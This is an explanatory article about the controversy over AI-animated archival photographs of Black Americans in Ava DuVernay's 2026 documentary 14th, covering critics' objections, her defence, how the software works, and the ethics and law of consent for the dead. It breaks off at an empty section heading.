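# Generative AI in Ava DuVernay's documentary 14th

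## The film, its animated photographs and the dispute

*14th* is a 2026 documentary by the American director Ava DuVernay about the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, citizenship and equal rights. DuVernay and her team used generative AI (software that produces new images, video, sound or text from patterns learned in training data) to alter archival photographs of Black Americans from the years after slavery, adding depth to some shots and making the people move in others. The dispute over AI concerns only the film's images. Critics objected as soon as the film screened in October 2026, and DuVernay defended the technique that same month. Reviewers were still raising the issue in late November, a week before the film reached Netflix.

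### The amendment and the film

The states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, during Reconstruction (1865 to 1877), when the federal government tried to rebuild the defeated South and settle the legal position of some four million people freed from slavery. The amendment's first section makes nearly everyone born on US soil a citizen, which reversed the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans could not be citizens. It also forbids any state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law (roughly, fair legal procedure) or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. A later section bars from office any official who swore to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection. The other sections cover seats in Congress, the public debt and Congress's power to enforce the amendment.

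DuVernay arranges the film around those five sections. In *14th review* for RogerEbert.com, Searles (2026) describes its central image as a black star on a red background, with one point for each section: citizenship, representation, insurrection, debt and enforcement. A hand tears at the star whenever the film turns to the weakening of another section, and the star is whole again at the end. The dispute over AI is about the photographs rather than these graphics. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026), Monica Castillo complains of the graphics' repetition but lists them separately from the AI-assisted images.

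The title refers to *13th*, DuVernay's 2016 documentary on the amendment that abolished slavery. That amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and the documentary linked such loopholes to the mass imprisonment of Black Americans today. *13th* opened the New York Film Festival, earned an Oscar nomination and won an Emmy. Pozirekides (2026), in *Ava DuVernay's 14th to Premiere on Netflix in December*, quotes DuVernay telling Netflix's house magazine, "If 13th asked who gets caged, then 14th asks who gets counted."

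DuVernay was already working on *14th* when President Donald Trump signed an order against birthright citizenship on the first day of his second term. She told Coyle (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Ava DuVernay on the battle over birthright citizenship and her new documentary*, that production took two and a half years. She planned to end the film with the Supreme Court's ruling, and in June 2026 the Court upheld birthright citizenship. But in the final year of production she decided that the story went well beyond the citizenship clause. Trump's proposed $1.8 billion fund to compensate political allies, which she calls the "insurrection fund", convinced her.

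DuVernay told Coyle that she had interviewed 150 people, while Netflix's announcement put the number of expert interviews at more than 50. The two numbers may count different things, since she was recalling everyone she had talked to while working out a sprawling subject. She also asked 316 conservatives to take part, including, by her account, every sitting Republican senator, member of Congress and governor. Four agreed. Pozirekides names three conservative participants: the Florida representative Anna Paulina Luna, the former senator Jeff Flake and the author Donald T. Critchlow. Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Stacey Abrams represent the other side of the argument, and the historians Eric Foner and David Blight speak as specialists in the period.

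At one point DuVernay was so sure that Netflix would drop the film, given the political climate, that she told her team to prepare an independent release. She had also considered releasing it before the November elections, but Abrams talked her out of it, arguing that people know how to get out the vote but know much less about what citizens should do afterwards.

*14th* premiered on Friday, October 9, 2026, as the closing film of the 64th New York Film Festival. Netflix gives this date, as does the festival's press release, preserved in Awards Radar's *64th New York Film Festival Announces Ava DuVernay's '14th' as Closing Night* (2026). The search-engine summary of Schwartz's *Ava DuVernay Doc '14th' to Make World Premiere* (2026) has October 6, but the article itself has October 9. The film then played AFI Fest, the American Film Institute's festival in Hollywood, on October 25, opened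 in selected US and UK cinemas on November 27, and began streaming on Netflix on December 4.

### What reviewers saw

Reviewers describe two different things under the one heading of AI, and the arguments about the film get muddled when people run them together.

One technique is a depth effect, in which software splits a still image into near and far layers and shifts them against each other so that the picture looks three-dimensional. Castillo writes in her A.V. Club review that this gives many of the stills "an odd stereoscopic quality". In an earlier essay for the same publication, *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026), she called the effect phony and somewhat uncanny, but a minor irritation compared with what comes later in the film.

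A later montage shows photographs that software has turned into moving shots, so that the people in them appear to be alive in front of a camera. The news site Decider reported on the day of the premiere that the subjects "blink, laugh, and fidget", a line quoted in Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026), an online explainer about the dispute. A Polish report published two days later, *Kolejny głośny film z problemami po ujawnieniu użycia AI* (Piwoński, 2026), describes black-and-white portraits whose sitters begin to blink and smile. Of these sources, only Castillo mentions that the movements repeat. She compares them to a looping GIF and to the enchanted photographs in the *Harry Potter* films, where a figure in a frame goes through the same few gestures over and over. None of these descriptions includes anyone in a photograph speaking.

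Adding depth to a photograph changes where the viewer seems to be standing, while adding movement changes what the sitter does. A woman who held still for a photographer now smiles at someone, and software generated the smile. An objection to the montage may therefore have little force against the layered stills, and a defence of the stills may not support the montage.

Accounts of who is in the photographs differ slightly. Searles places the people in the Reconstruction era, which would date the pictures before 1878. Token Runner, citing The Hollywood Reporter and the film site World of Reel, places them more loosely in the "post-slavery era". Castillo, in her essay for The A.V. Club, says the moving shots show mostly Black social clubs and school photographs. A school class from the 1890s would fit Token Runner's label and Castillo's description, but not Searles's dating. Under either dating,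 the sitters lived in the first decades after the amendment made Black Americans citizens, which is presumably why DuVernay wanted them on screen.

Objections began on the evening of the premiere, when Adlakha (2026), in *'14th' Review* for TheWrap, wrote that the way the film "manipulates" archival images put its artistic aims in doubt, although he thought its politics lucid and the film important. By October 11, Piwoński was reporting that even favourable reviews had reservations about the AI, and that critics were asking what right anyone had to process the likenesses of real people who cannot consent. Searles and Castillo both disliked the film as a whole and counted the animation among its faults. Because reviewers who otherwise favoured the film shared the complaint, it is harder to attribute to hostility towards the film's message.

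### DuVernay's defence

DuVernay first explained the images at a press conference during the New York festival, which Decider reported on October 9. According to Olivia Singh's summary in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), DuVernay said that post-production tools had given the photographs a 3D quality like that of a stereoscope. A stereoscope is a viewer, popular in the nineteenth century, that shows each eye a photograph of the same scene taken from a slightly different position. The brain combines the two into one scene with depth.

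The comparison is shrewd. Americans of the 1860s and 1870s looked at stereoscope cards in their own parlours, so a viewer who accepts it will see the effect more as a revival of how people then used photographs than as an intrusion from 2026. But the comparison fits only the layered stills, not the montage, because a stereoscope gives a picture depth and leaves everyone in it still. Searles, writing from the festival, recalls that DuVernay sounded excited at the press conference, and thought she assumed the audience was interested in the technique.

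DuVernay gave The Hollywood Reporter a longer answer on Sunday, October 25, the last day of AFI Fest according to Screen Daily. Singh's report in The A.V. Club quotes it. She said the film-makers had not used AI to "fabricate a person or make an avatar of a person", or to imitate a voice and have it say things its owner never said. They had "actually animated some photos that are in the public domain". Works in the public domain have no copyright protection, so anyone may copy or change them. She said that, from what she had been hearing, the animation "does bring people closer to that time in history", which had been the goal. She added that people would have to see the film for themselves and "make their decisions about how they feel".

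The denials cover the uses of AI that most alarm people who make or watch documentaries, such as an invented witness or a cloned voice, and nothing in the published reviews contradicts them. They do not settle what to call a smile that a real person never gave. The point about the public domain addresses whether the production had the legal right to use the pictures, which the critics had not questioned. On closeness to the past, DuVernay cited the reactions that had reached her by late October, after two festivals. Those reactions came from people who chose to attend a screening and then to speak to her or to someone who would tell her.

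In the same interview she said that film-makers now have to be "really sober" about how far the technology runs through the whole film-making process. The remark could be a call for caution or advice to accept that AI is already everywhere in production. Singh takes it as a defence of the tools, and the rest of the interview supports that reading. Netflix is a willing partner in using them. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors earlier in 2026 that the company had used generative AI in 300 projects.

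Singh's report appeared on October 26, with a headline that recast DuVernay's last remark as an invitation to make up your own mind about AI "in her new doc". Her remark was narrower than that. She was talking about some old photographs that her team had animated, and about how people feel after watching them. Few people could judge the photographs for themselves at the time, since the film would not open in cinemas for another month.

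DuVernay has given several interviews since, around the cinema and streaming releases, but the interviewers did not promote them as discussions of the images. In *Filmmaker Ava DuVernay challenges the stories America tells about itself in '14th'*, Mosley (2026) introduces the conversation broadcast on NPR's Fresh Air on November 24 as one about citizenship and equal rights. The Associated Press interview of November 30 does not mention AI. On December 4, the day of the streaming release, PBS News' *Ava DuVernay explores the history and meaning of the 14th Amendment* (2026) presented the film through the history of the amendment. Neither Netflix's August announcement nor the description on its *Watch 14TH* page, where subscribers start the film, mentions AI.

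### What the production has not disclosed

DuVernay and Netflix have not said which software produced the animation. Token Runner reports that Adlakha's review in TheWrap names a vendor. That review is the only source for the claim, and Token Runner could not confirm it and left out the company's name.

The number of altered shots is also unknown. Castillo describes depth added to "many stills" and movement gathered in a montage, but this is a critic's rough impression from one or two viewings, not a count. The amount matters because, in a 100-minute film, twenty seconds of moving portraits would be a rather different choice from five minutes of them. It is also unclear whether the same software made both effects. Castillo attributes the depth to generative AI, while DuVernay, in Singh's summary, spoke of post-production tools, which could equally mean the older method, in which an editor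 cuts a figure out of its background by hand and slides the pieces apart. It is not known whether the shots are labelled on screen.

The most awkward gap is the missing list of animated photographs. DuVernay told Coyle that the Smithsonian had been very helpful with research, and she interviewed Carla Hayden, then head of the Library of Congress, for the film. Both institutions hold large collections of historical photographs, but nobody has said that the animated ones came from either. Without titles or catalogue numbers, an outsider cannot check that the pictures are in the public domain, learn whether an archive recorded the sitters' names, or compare the moving shots with the original prints to see what the software added.

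## What the software adds to a photograph, and whether that is fabrication

Nobody outside the production can compare the moving shots in *14th* with the original prints. But the methods for making such shots are publicly known, and we can use them to work out which parts of a shot came from a nineteenth-century camera and which from software. Software supplies a few narrow strips of background in the layered stills and nearly everything that happens on screen in the montage.

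### Five ways to treat an old photograph

| Treatment | What the film-maker does | What the original camera never recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Repairs scratches, dust and fading | Guessed patches under the damage |
| Pan and zoom | Moves a frame across the picture | Nothing |
| Depth effect | Splits the picture into layers and slides them apart | Strips of background behind the people |
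| Generated motion | Has a model build a moving shot from the picture | All the movement, and whatever the movement uncovers |
| Avatar with a synthetic voice | Builds a likeness that speaks | The speech, the mouth movements and often the words |

Panning and zooming over photographs has long been standard in historical documentaries. In *City of Gold* (1957), Colin Low and Wolf Koenig used an animation camera to move slowly over photographs of the Klondike Gold Rush, and Ken Burns has cited their film as a forerunner of his own work, according to the encyclopedia article *Still image film*. The director chooses what the viewer looks at first, but everything on screen is in the original photograph.

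Reviewers report the depth effect and generated motion in *14th*. In the *14th review* for the British magazine Sight and Sound, Abiba Coulibaly writes that the animated photographs appear in the film's historical first half and describes them as scenes of African American daily life.

The table runs roughly from the treatments that add the least to those that add the most, but a film-maker can use even one near the bottom scrupulously. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes how the director Haley Watson made a synthetic voice for her documentary *On Top*. Her subject, Jaime, had written diary entries before transitioning, and Jaime's voice had changed since. Watson used a tool from the company ElevenLabs to recreate the earlier voice from old recordings. Jaime then read the entries aloud, and the tool transferred the inflections of that reading to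 the earlier voice. The sound is synthetic, but Jaime wrote the words, performed them and took part throughout. A sitter who is made to laugh in a generated shot contributes only a face and a pose, and the laugh is generated by someone else's software.

### How a flat picture gains depth

The software first estimates how far each part of the scene was from the camera. One photograph does not contain distances, so the program relies on cues it has learned from many other pictures, such as people looking smaller further off, near things blocking far things, and floors rising towards the horizon. It then cuts the picture into layers, perhaps the sitter, her chair and the wall, and slides them sideways by different amounts during the shot. Moving the sitter's layer uncovers a strip of wall that she had blocked, which the software has to fill, usually with more of the same wall. Editors who made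 the effect by hand had to paint in these strips themselves.

Simple geometry gives the distance that each layer should slide. Picture a camera pointing straight at an object. Move the camera sideways, and the object now lies off to one side by the same amount. By similar triangles, its image travels across the picture by

shift = focal length × sideways movement ÷ distance to the object

The focal length is the distance from the lens to the image, here in pixels. To imitate human vision, the imaginary camera moves sideways by the distance between the eyes, about 6.5 centimetres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sitter 2 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.065 ÷ 2 = 32.5 pixels, and a wall 6 metres away shifts by about 10.8 pixels. The sitter therefore shifts 21.7 pixels further than the wall, exposing a strip of that width that the software has to invent. If she is 600 pixels tall, the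 strip holds about 13,000 pixels, or 1.3% of a picture measuring 1,000 by 1,000. If the camera moves 20 centimetres instead, the strip widens to about 67 pixels, or 4% of the picture.

A genuine stereograph, the pair of photographs on a stereoscope card, needs no filling, because the part of the wall that the sitter hides in one view is visible in the other. The two views, taken about 6.5 centimetres apart, can also be used to measure distance. If the shift between them is 32.5 pixels, running the formula backwards shows that the sitter was 2 metres from the lens. The same calculation on a depth effect only gives back the software's own estimate, which can easily be wrong for nineteenth-century portraits. Studios often posed people in front of a painted garden or balustrade. A stereograph would show that the garden was a flat canvas, but a program that relies on perspective may place it twenty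 metres back.

DuVernay's comparison with the stereoscope therefore fits how the layered stills look but not what they record. Still, the software invents little, and what it invents is in the background, behind the people. Castillo's objection in The A.V. Club that the added motion is unnecessary is about taste. It would be an exaggeration to call guessed wallpaper a fabrication unless the film then used the wallpaper as evidence.

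### How a model makes the sitter move

Whichever software DuVernay's team used, most image-to-video generation follows a common pattern. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its open video model, describes this pattern in detail.

1. A network compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers. In Wan, one cell of the grid covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. The program fills the grid for the whole shot with random numbers, the equivalent of static on an old television.
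3. Another network, which engineers have trained on a huge collection of real videos, removes the static a little at a time. At every step it also receives the compressed photograph, usually with a written instruction such as "the woman smiles", and these steer the result towards a video that could start from that picture.
4. A decoder expands the finished grid into full-size frames.

To train the network, engineers mix a real clip with static in some proportion and have the network predict the direction from static to clip. The mixture is (1 − *t*) × static + *t* × clip, where *t* runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict clip − static. To make a new video, the program starts from pure static at *t* = 0 and takes a few dozen short steps along the predicted direction. The network learned those directions from films of other people, and when the photograph doesn't determine a movement,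 which is nearly always the case, those films and the starting static do.

A four-second shot at 24 frames a second has 96 frames. The photograph supplies one of them, normally the first, and the model generates the other 95. Even the first frame has usually been compressed and decompressed, which makes it a close copy of the scan, so the shot contains at most one recorded frame. If the film loops the shot three times, like the GIFs Castillo compares it to, viewers watch 288 frames but still see only one recorded moment.

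If an editor runs the same photograph through the same model twice, changing only the random numbers it starts from, a seated woman might smile and turn to the man on her left in one clip but look down and smooth her skirt in the other. Both clips begin with the same frame and may look natural, but because of the random numbers alone, they show incompatible versions of the same four seconds.

Information theory has a general result that covers this case, the data-processing inequality. Let M stand for how the woman really moved, P for the photograph and V for the generated video. The software learns about her only through the photograph, so V cannot carry more information about M than P already does:

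information in V about M ≤ information in P about M

The model contains general information about how people move, and a defender could fairly say that people in 1870 blinked and fidgeted much as people do now. That makes the movement plausible for a human being but gives no reason to think that this woman made it.

For photographs from Reconstruction, the movement the software adds may even contradict what the photograph shows. A studio portrait on the glass and metal plates of the period commonly took several seconds to expose, and many studios had an iron stand to brace the sitter's head. Anyone who moved came out blurred, so a sharp face is good evidence that the sitter kept still for those seconds, roughly the length of a generated shot. Faster plates spread from about 1880, so this argument is much weaker if the school photographs date from the 1890s.

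### What happens to the faces

A generated face can look less like the sitter's as the shot goes on. The photograph shows her from one side, so when she turns her head, the model has to generate features the photograph doesn't show. Group pictures, such as the club and school photographs that Castillo mentions in The A.V. Club, are harder because each face is small. A child's face 40 pixels wide spans only five cells in a grid like Wan's.

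Engineers often measure drift with a face-recognition network, which scores how closely the face in each later frame matches the face in the first. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a US government evaluation of nearly 200 algorithms, found that many mistook one person for another more often when the faces were Black or Asian than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. If used on this film, a network with that fault would keep reporting a match after a Black sitter's face had turned into somebody else's. Recognition software has improved since, so the size of the problem today is uncertain, but the error would tend to make drift look smaller than it is. An outsider without the original prints can only compare the frames of a shot with one another.

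In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the three directors of the Alliance, a group of documentary archive researchers, point out that most physical film and sound archives remain undigitised, so the models' training clips are an incomplete record of the past. They advise film-makers to check the output for stereotypes and for overcorrection against them. A model trained on little footage of nineteenth-century life probably takes its gestures from modern video. Whole scenes can also be wrong. KQED's *How AI Could Ruin Documentary Film by Polluting the Truth* describes an AI-generated clip of a California Gold Rush town that looks quite unlike a real one. In *14th*, the photograph establishes the clothes, the room and the people, but not how a schoolgirl in that room would have laughed in front of her teacher.

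### DuVernay's argument, premise by premise

DuVernay's statement, which Singh quotes in The A.V. Club, was that her team did not use AI "to fabricate a person", make an avatar or put words in anyone's mouth. As an answer to the critics, it amounts to this:

1. To fabricate is to invent a person, or to invent words for a real one.
2. The people in the photographs were real, and the film gives them no words.
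3. So the film fabricates nothing.

The conclusion goes further than DuVernay's statement, which taken literally says only that nobody in the photographs is made up. There is no reason to doubt that, but the critics had not accused her of making people up. Jordan Ruimy of World of Reel, whom Token Runner quotes, objected to "having their faces made to blink and smile". To answer that objection, she needs the stronger conclusion, which depends on the first premise.

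The first premise is too narrow, because people can fabricate actions, expressions and events as well as persons and speech. Suppose a reporter writes that a senator wept in a closed meeting, although no one who was there saw it. The senator is real and the reporter has invented no words, but an editor would still call the story a fabrication. A better definition is that to fabricate is to make up a detail about real people or events and present it as though someone had observed or recorded it. Invention alone is not enough, since historical novelists also make up such details but present them as fiction.

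The montage plainly contains invention in this sense. The Archival Producers Alliance's *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, the French edition of the guidelines it published in September 2024, supports the wider definition. The Alliance asks for extra care whenever film-makers have a real person say *or do* something they never said or did. DuVernay's denials cover only invented speech, but the montage mostly shows its sitters doing things rather than speaking.

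Token Runner suggests that her defence relies on an exemption in the same guidelines for minor alterations such as retouching, restoration and raising the resolution of a picture. That exemption does not cover the montage, because restoration tries to recover what was on the plate, and a laugh that begins after the exposure was never there. The Alliance does apply its guidelines to changes to a primary source that alter its meaning and could mislead an audience, though it leaves film-makers to judge where the line falls in each case.

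### The film camera that was not there

Whether the invention amounts to fabrication depends on how the film presents it. The Alliance encourages film-makers to keep a primary source in its original form, without animating it, adding colour or changing its proportions, or else to alert the audience. It warns that turning a photograph into a moving image, as *14th* does, "could imply that a moving image camera was at an event" when none was.

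No film camera could have recorded Reconstruction. The oldest surviving film from a single-lens camera, a few seconds of people walking round a garden in Leeds, dates from 1888, eleven years after the period ended. This helps DuVernay to some extent, because a viewer who knows the dates cannot mistake a moving Reconstruction portrait for footage, just as nobody mistakes a computer-generated dinosaur for footage of a real one.

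Viewers know that footage of a living dinosaur can't be real, but a black-and-white classroom is harder to date, and few viewers know that film cameras go back only to about 1888. If some of Castillo's school pictures come from the late 1890s, film cameras did exist when they were taken, and a few films showed Black Americans. William Selig's short film *Something Good – Negro Kiss* (1898) shows two Black performers laughing, embracing and kissing. A viewer who had seen it and knew early cinema well would have more reason than most to mistake a generated shot for a lost reel.

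A viewer who knows enough film history to realise that no film camera was in the room may still believe, wrongly, that the software has *recovered* the movement by working out from the photograph how the woman must have smiled. The belief is plausible because restoration does recover things, and reviewers and publicists talk of bringing pictures "to life". The two runs of the same photograph show why it is wrong, but a cinema audience sees only one run. The Alliance's example does not cover this second mistake, which seems more likely than the first among people who have read anything about what AI can do.

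### Why a photograph counts as a record

The objection to generated motion draws on an old idea about photographs. The French critic André Bazin argued in "The Ontology of the Photographic Image" (1945) that people trust a photograph more than a painting because a lens and a sensitive plate form the image automatically, whereas a painting depends on the painter's hand and judgement. Even a blurred, faded snapshot therefore has an authority that the most skilful portrait in oils lacks. Bazin added that cinema also records time, so that a film preserves duration itself, "change mummified, as it were". In an animated photograph, the camera recorded the face but software generated the movement, and a viewer cannot see where one ends and the other begins.

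The American philosopher Kendall Walton made the idea testable. In "Transparent Pictures" (1984), he claimed that we literally see people through photographs, much as we see them through mirrors and telescopes, because if the scene had been different, the photograph would have been different, whatever the photographer believed. He imagines an explorer who comes out of the jungle with a sketch of a dinosaur. If the explorer was hallucinating, the sketch would still show the dinosaur because it follows what the explorer thought was there, whereas a photograph would show the empty clearing.

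Walton's test concerns whether an image depends on the *scene*, and the generated movement fails it. The software may seem to pass because an image-to-video model has no beliefs about the sitter and does not hallucinate as an explorer does, so its output depends mechanically on the photograph. But if the woman had burst out laughing a moment after the photographer covered the lens, the plate and the generated video would have been the same. If the editor had started from different static, the video would have shown a different gesture, although nothing about the woman's afternoon in 1870 had changed. Her face does pass the test in the opening frame and throughout a layered still, since sliding a layer sideways leaves her expression alone.

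Many philosophers reject Walton's claim that we literally see the dead through their photographs. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, in "On the Epistemic Value of Photographs" (2004), argue that seeing something tells you where it is in relation to you, and a photograph does not. They still think photographs carry information about how things looked, and the case against generated motion depends only on that claim.

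Old photographs were also staged and altered, as a defender might point out. Sitters put on their best clothes and held props, retouchers scraped at negatives, and at Gettysburg in 1863 Alexander Gardner's team moved a dead soldier to make a better picture. The Alliance concedes that archives can be biased. But these cameras still recorded people who had posed and a body that was lying there. Gardner's deceit was in the arrangement and the caption, and historians could expose it by comparing the photographs. The Alliance argues that people can find out who made a primary source and why, and debate both. A historian could trace a generated smile only to a random number and several million training clips of strangers.

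### The reply from reenactment

Documentaries have used reenactment for nearly as long as the form has existed. The director stages a past event that no camera recorded, usually with actors. An actor playing a freedman in 1868 invents every gesture, yet few people call the result a fabrication. If that is acceptable, a generated gesture may be acceptable too.

Rachel Antell, co-director of the Alliance, told Howzell (2024), in *Archival Producers Alliance*, that AI sits "on a continuum" with earlier debates over re-creations. The Alliance's guidelines ask film-makers to give a generated image the same thought, accuracy and sensitivity as a traditional re-creation, but the Alliance judges the risk to be greater because generation takes so little time and money. A director who hires actors has to choose a costume, a room and a gesture, with a historian's advice if the budget allows, while a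 model can produce gestures that nobody has thought about. The speed and low cost make carelessness easier, though a careful director could also use them to generate fifty versions and show them all to a historian.

The stronger reply is that an actor is visibly someone else. The film theorist Bill Nichols, in "Documentary Reenactment and the Fantasmatic Subject" (2008), argues that a reenactment works only if viewers recognise it as one. It lacks footage's direct physical link to the event, but it can show how someone now imagines or remembers that event. The French critic Jean-Louis Comolli had earlier described the actor in a historical film as "a body too many", because the audience is aware of both the performer and the dead person being portrayed. An animated photograph has no extra body. The face on screen is the portrayed person's own, so the gesture lacks the usual sign that someone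 is performing it.

This reply works less well for unknown people than for famous ones. Viewers know that an actor is not Abraham Lincoln because they know Lincoln's face, but they have never seen the members of an 1870s social club, so an actor in the right clothes could pass for one. Viewers can usually recognise a reenactment by other signs, such as the colour, the smooth camera movement and the evident presence of a crew, but directors can remove those too. For *Mighty Times: The Children's March*, a short documentary about the 1963 civil rights protests in Birmingham, Alabama, the film-makers shot crowd scenes with actors, using vintage cameras and distressed film stock, then cut them together with real footage. The film won an Oscar in 2005, and a row followed over whether viewers could tell the reenactments from the real footage.

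By the same reasoning, a generated shot could be as honest as a good re-enactment if viewers recognise it as generated. Howzell reports that the Alliance took several of its suggested signals, such as a colour filter, a special frame or a different aspect ratio, from the ways film-makers already mark re-enactments. Some viewers of *14th* may get an accidental signal from the looping that Castillo mocks, because a figure who repeats one gesture exactly is a strong hint that the shot is artificial. But that signal comes from poor execution, so it would be an odd reason to call the montage honest.

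The critics disagree about using actors. Castillo thinks DuVernay could easily have staged the club and school scenes, or just shown the photographs, and accuses the production of "cheaping out". Searles's *14th review* is more critical of reenactment. It faults DuVernay's 2023 film *Origin* for casting an actor as Trayvon Martin, the Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer shot dead in Florida in 2012, and sees the same mistake in *14th*, which animates history when plain presentation would do. By Searles's reasoning, hiring actors would have solved little. On the narrower question of fabrication, Castillo has the stronger argument, because a staged classroom would have given invented gestures to invented pupils and left the real children in the photograph unaltered.

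### Colour, and a smile

Colourised film is a useful check on the definition, because most people accept it even though it contains a great deal of guesswork. For his First World War documentary *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), Peter Jackson had old footage coloured and brought up to modern speed. If a cameraman had cranked at 16 frames a second, Jackson's team would need 96 frames to show four seconds at 24 frames a second, and 32 of those would coincide with recorded ones. The software would make the other 64, each falling between two recorded moments a sixteenth of a second apart. It would have very little room to be wrong about the position of a soldier's arm, because the recorded frames show where the arm was just before and just after. When software generates a shot from a single photograph, it has a known starting point but no later frame to limit its guesses.

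Some added colour is based on evidence and some is guessed. Surviving uniforms show what khaki looked like, so a colourist who paints a tunic brown is working from evidence, but nobody can look up the colour of an unnamed girl's dress in 1870. Photographic plates of the time make guessing harder because they responded strongly to blue light and hardly at all to red, so a red dress and a black one could come out nearly the same shade. A colourist who makes the dress red is inventing a detail, although the dress did have some colour, viewers mostly understand that colour was added to black-and-white material later, and the exact colour matters little. By the definition above, this invention becomes a fabrication only if the film presents the colour as known.

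Adding a smile to an unsmiling sitter is much less innocent. DuVernay's first premise would allow it, since the person is real and says nothing. But most people would say that a still portrait with a smile painted on had been doctored, and it is hard to see why a smile that takes two seconds to appear should be judged less harshly. The added smile replaces an expression that the camera recorded, and it changes what a viewer would infer about the sitter's mood and character.

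The sitter may also have chosen that expression. Long exposures made smiles difficult and the conventions of the time discouraged them, but some Black Americans had a further reason not to smile. Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped slavery, sat for about 160 known photographs and almost never smiled, because he wanted to counter the caricature of the cheerful slave. That caricature was part of the Lost Cause, the romantic myth of the Confederacy that, as Coulibaly notes, *14th* sets out to dismantle. Nobody knows whether the people in DuVernay's photographs shared Douglass's reasons. If any did, the software has changed an expression they chose deliberately.

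## Consent and respect for people who are dead

DuVernay has said that the photographs are in the public domain, which means that no copyright owner can forbid copying them. Her critics are asking about two other kinds of permission, which don't depend on copyright. The people in the photographs may have had wishes about how others would see the pictures, and their descendants, or a community that regards the pictures as part of its own history, may have wishes now.

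### What copyright leaves open

DuVernay is very probably right about the copyright. Any photograph published in the United States before 1931 is now in the public domain, and so are most unpublished ones from the nineteenth century. But copyright was not designed to protect the sitter. *Lanier v. Harvard Settles*, in Cultural Property News, explains that US law normally treats a photograph as the property of the photographer or a legal successor, and that appearing in it does not give a person any ownership.

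Stephanie Jenkins of the Archival Producers Alliance told KQED that "some things that are legal are not necessarily ethical", and DuVernay acted on that distinction when making *13th*, which includes phone videos of police officers killing Black Americans. *Ava DuVernay Talks New Doc '13TH' At NYFF Press Conference* (Laudo, 2016) reports that she asked the victims' families for permission to use the videos, although the law did not require it. She was appalled that "anyone can use it and not even ask your permission". Calling the families distressed her so much that her sister Tera, the film's lead researcher, took over the calls.

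Those deaths were recent and the families were grieving, which is hardly the case for the people in a club portrait from the 1870s. Still, DuVernay asked permission even though the recordings showed real events and she meant to use them as evidence. In 2016, at least, she did not think that having the right to use a picture removed the need to ask.

DuVernay has not said whether anyone looked for relatives of the people in *14th*. Asking all of them would be hopeless, because there would be too many and they would not agree with one another. If each generation averages two and a half children, a girl photographed in 1870 has about 98 great-great-great-grandchildren (2.5 to the fifth power), and a class of thirty has nearly 3,000. An institution is easier to ask. Howard and Fisk, two Black universities founded just after the Civil War, still exist and keep archives, as do some old churches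 and lodges. If a school photograph came from a place like that, the production could have contacted the institution.

### Laws on digital replicas of the dead

Several US states now restrict digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-generated likenesses of identifiable people, and some of these laws protect the dead. California's law is the most relevant to film. Since January 2025, anyone who puts a dead person's digital replica in a film without the rights holder's consent can owe at least $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years after death.

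For the California law to apply to a film released in December 2026, a sitter would therefore have to have died after December 1956. Some could have lived that long. A six-year-old photographed at school in 1877 would have been 85 by then, and one photographed in 1895 would have been 67. But the law covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, which includes film stars and athletes but almost nobody in an unlabelled school picture.

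California law might not protect even a famous sitter. It lets a documentary portray people as themselves without consent, unless the makers intend viewers to take the replica for an authentic recording and it does create that impression. A generated smile on a real face could plausibly fall under that exception, but a claimant would have to prove both the intention and the effect.

Other laws help even less. New York's law covers only people who died on or after May 29, 2021. Indiana's protection lasts 100 years after death, but it also requires commercial value and exempts films. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right lasting at most 70 years after death, with an exemption for documentaries much like California's. Claims for defamation or invasion of privacy generally end when the person dies.

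The unnamed sitters in *14th* almost certainly have no protection under these laws, so any obligation the production had to them was moral. Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect the money famous people can earn from their likenesses, and a laundress photographed in 1870 had no such earnings to protect.

### The critics' argument in four steps

The objections about consent and respect fit together into one argument:

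1. The people in the photographs cannot agree to what software does with their faces.
2. The software makes them do things they never did.
3. The film could have managed without it.
4. Making people do things they never did, without their agreement and without need, is disrespectful.

Critics object to the animation on grounds of consent or respect, but no one critic raises both. In a World of Reel piece that Token Runner quotes, Jordan Ruimy objects that these are "people who can't consent" to the blinking and smiling. In the RogerEbert.com review of *14th*, Jourdain Searles finds no narrative purpose in the animation and no respect for "the unique lives captured in those images", but does not mention consent.

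Monica Castillo's October essay for The A.V. Club largely dismisses the question of permission. She compares the montage to *Rogue One* (2016), in which the *Star Wars* film-makers brought back one of Peter Cushing's characters using a digital likeness of the actor, who had died in 1994. She says Cushing's estate at least agreed, but that animating the dead "still looks ghoulish" with or without permission. If she is right, the montage would have been objectionable even if all 3,000 descendants had consented in writing. Her objection resembles the feeling many people have about disturbing a grave, and it will do little to persuade anyone who doesn't share that feeling.

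The comparison with Peter Cushing is partly unfair to DuVernay, since *Rogue One* gave him new dialogue and a part in a new story after his death, while the sitters in *14th* only blink, laugh and fidget. But it also understates the problem of consent in her film, because Cushing was a career actor who had chosen to play the same character in 1977, whereas nobody in a club photograph had agreed to perform anything.

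The second step of the argument holds for the montage but not for the layered stills, where the faces do not change. The first step, that the dead cannot consent, is obviously true but would rule out too much on its own, because they cannot consent to biographies, exhibitions or a slow pan across their portraits either. Searles and Castillo would have been content with the plain photographs. The critics therefore need to explain why animating a portrait requires more consent than displaying it.

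### The Alliance's advice

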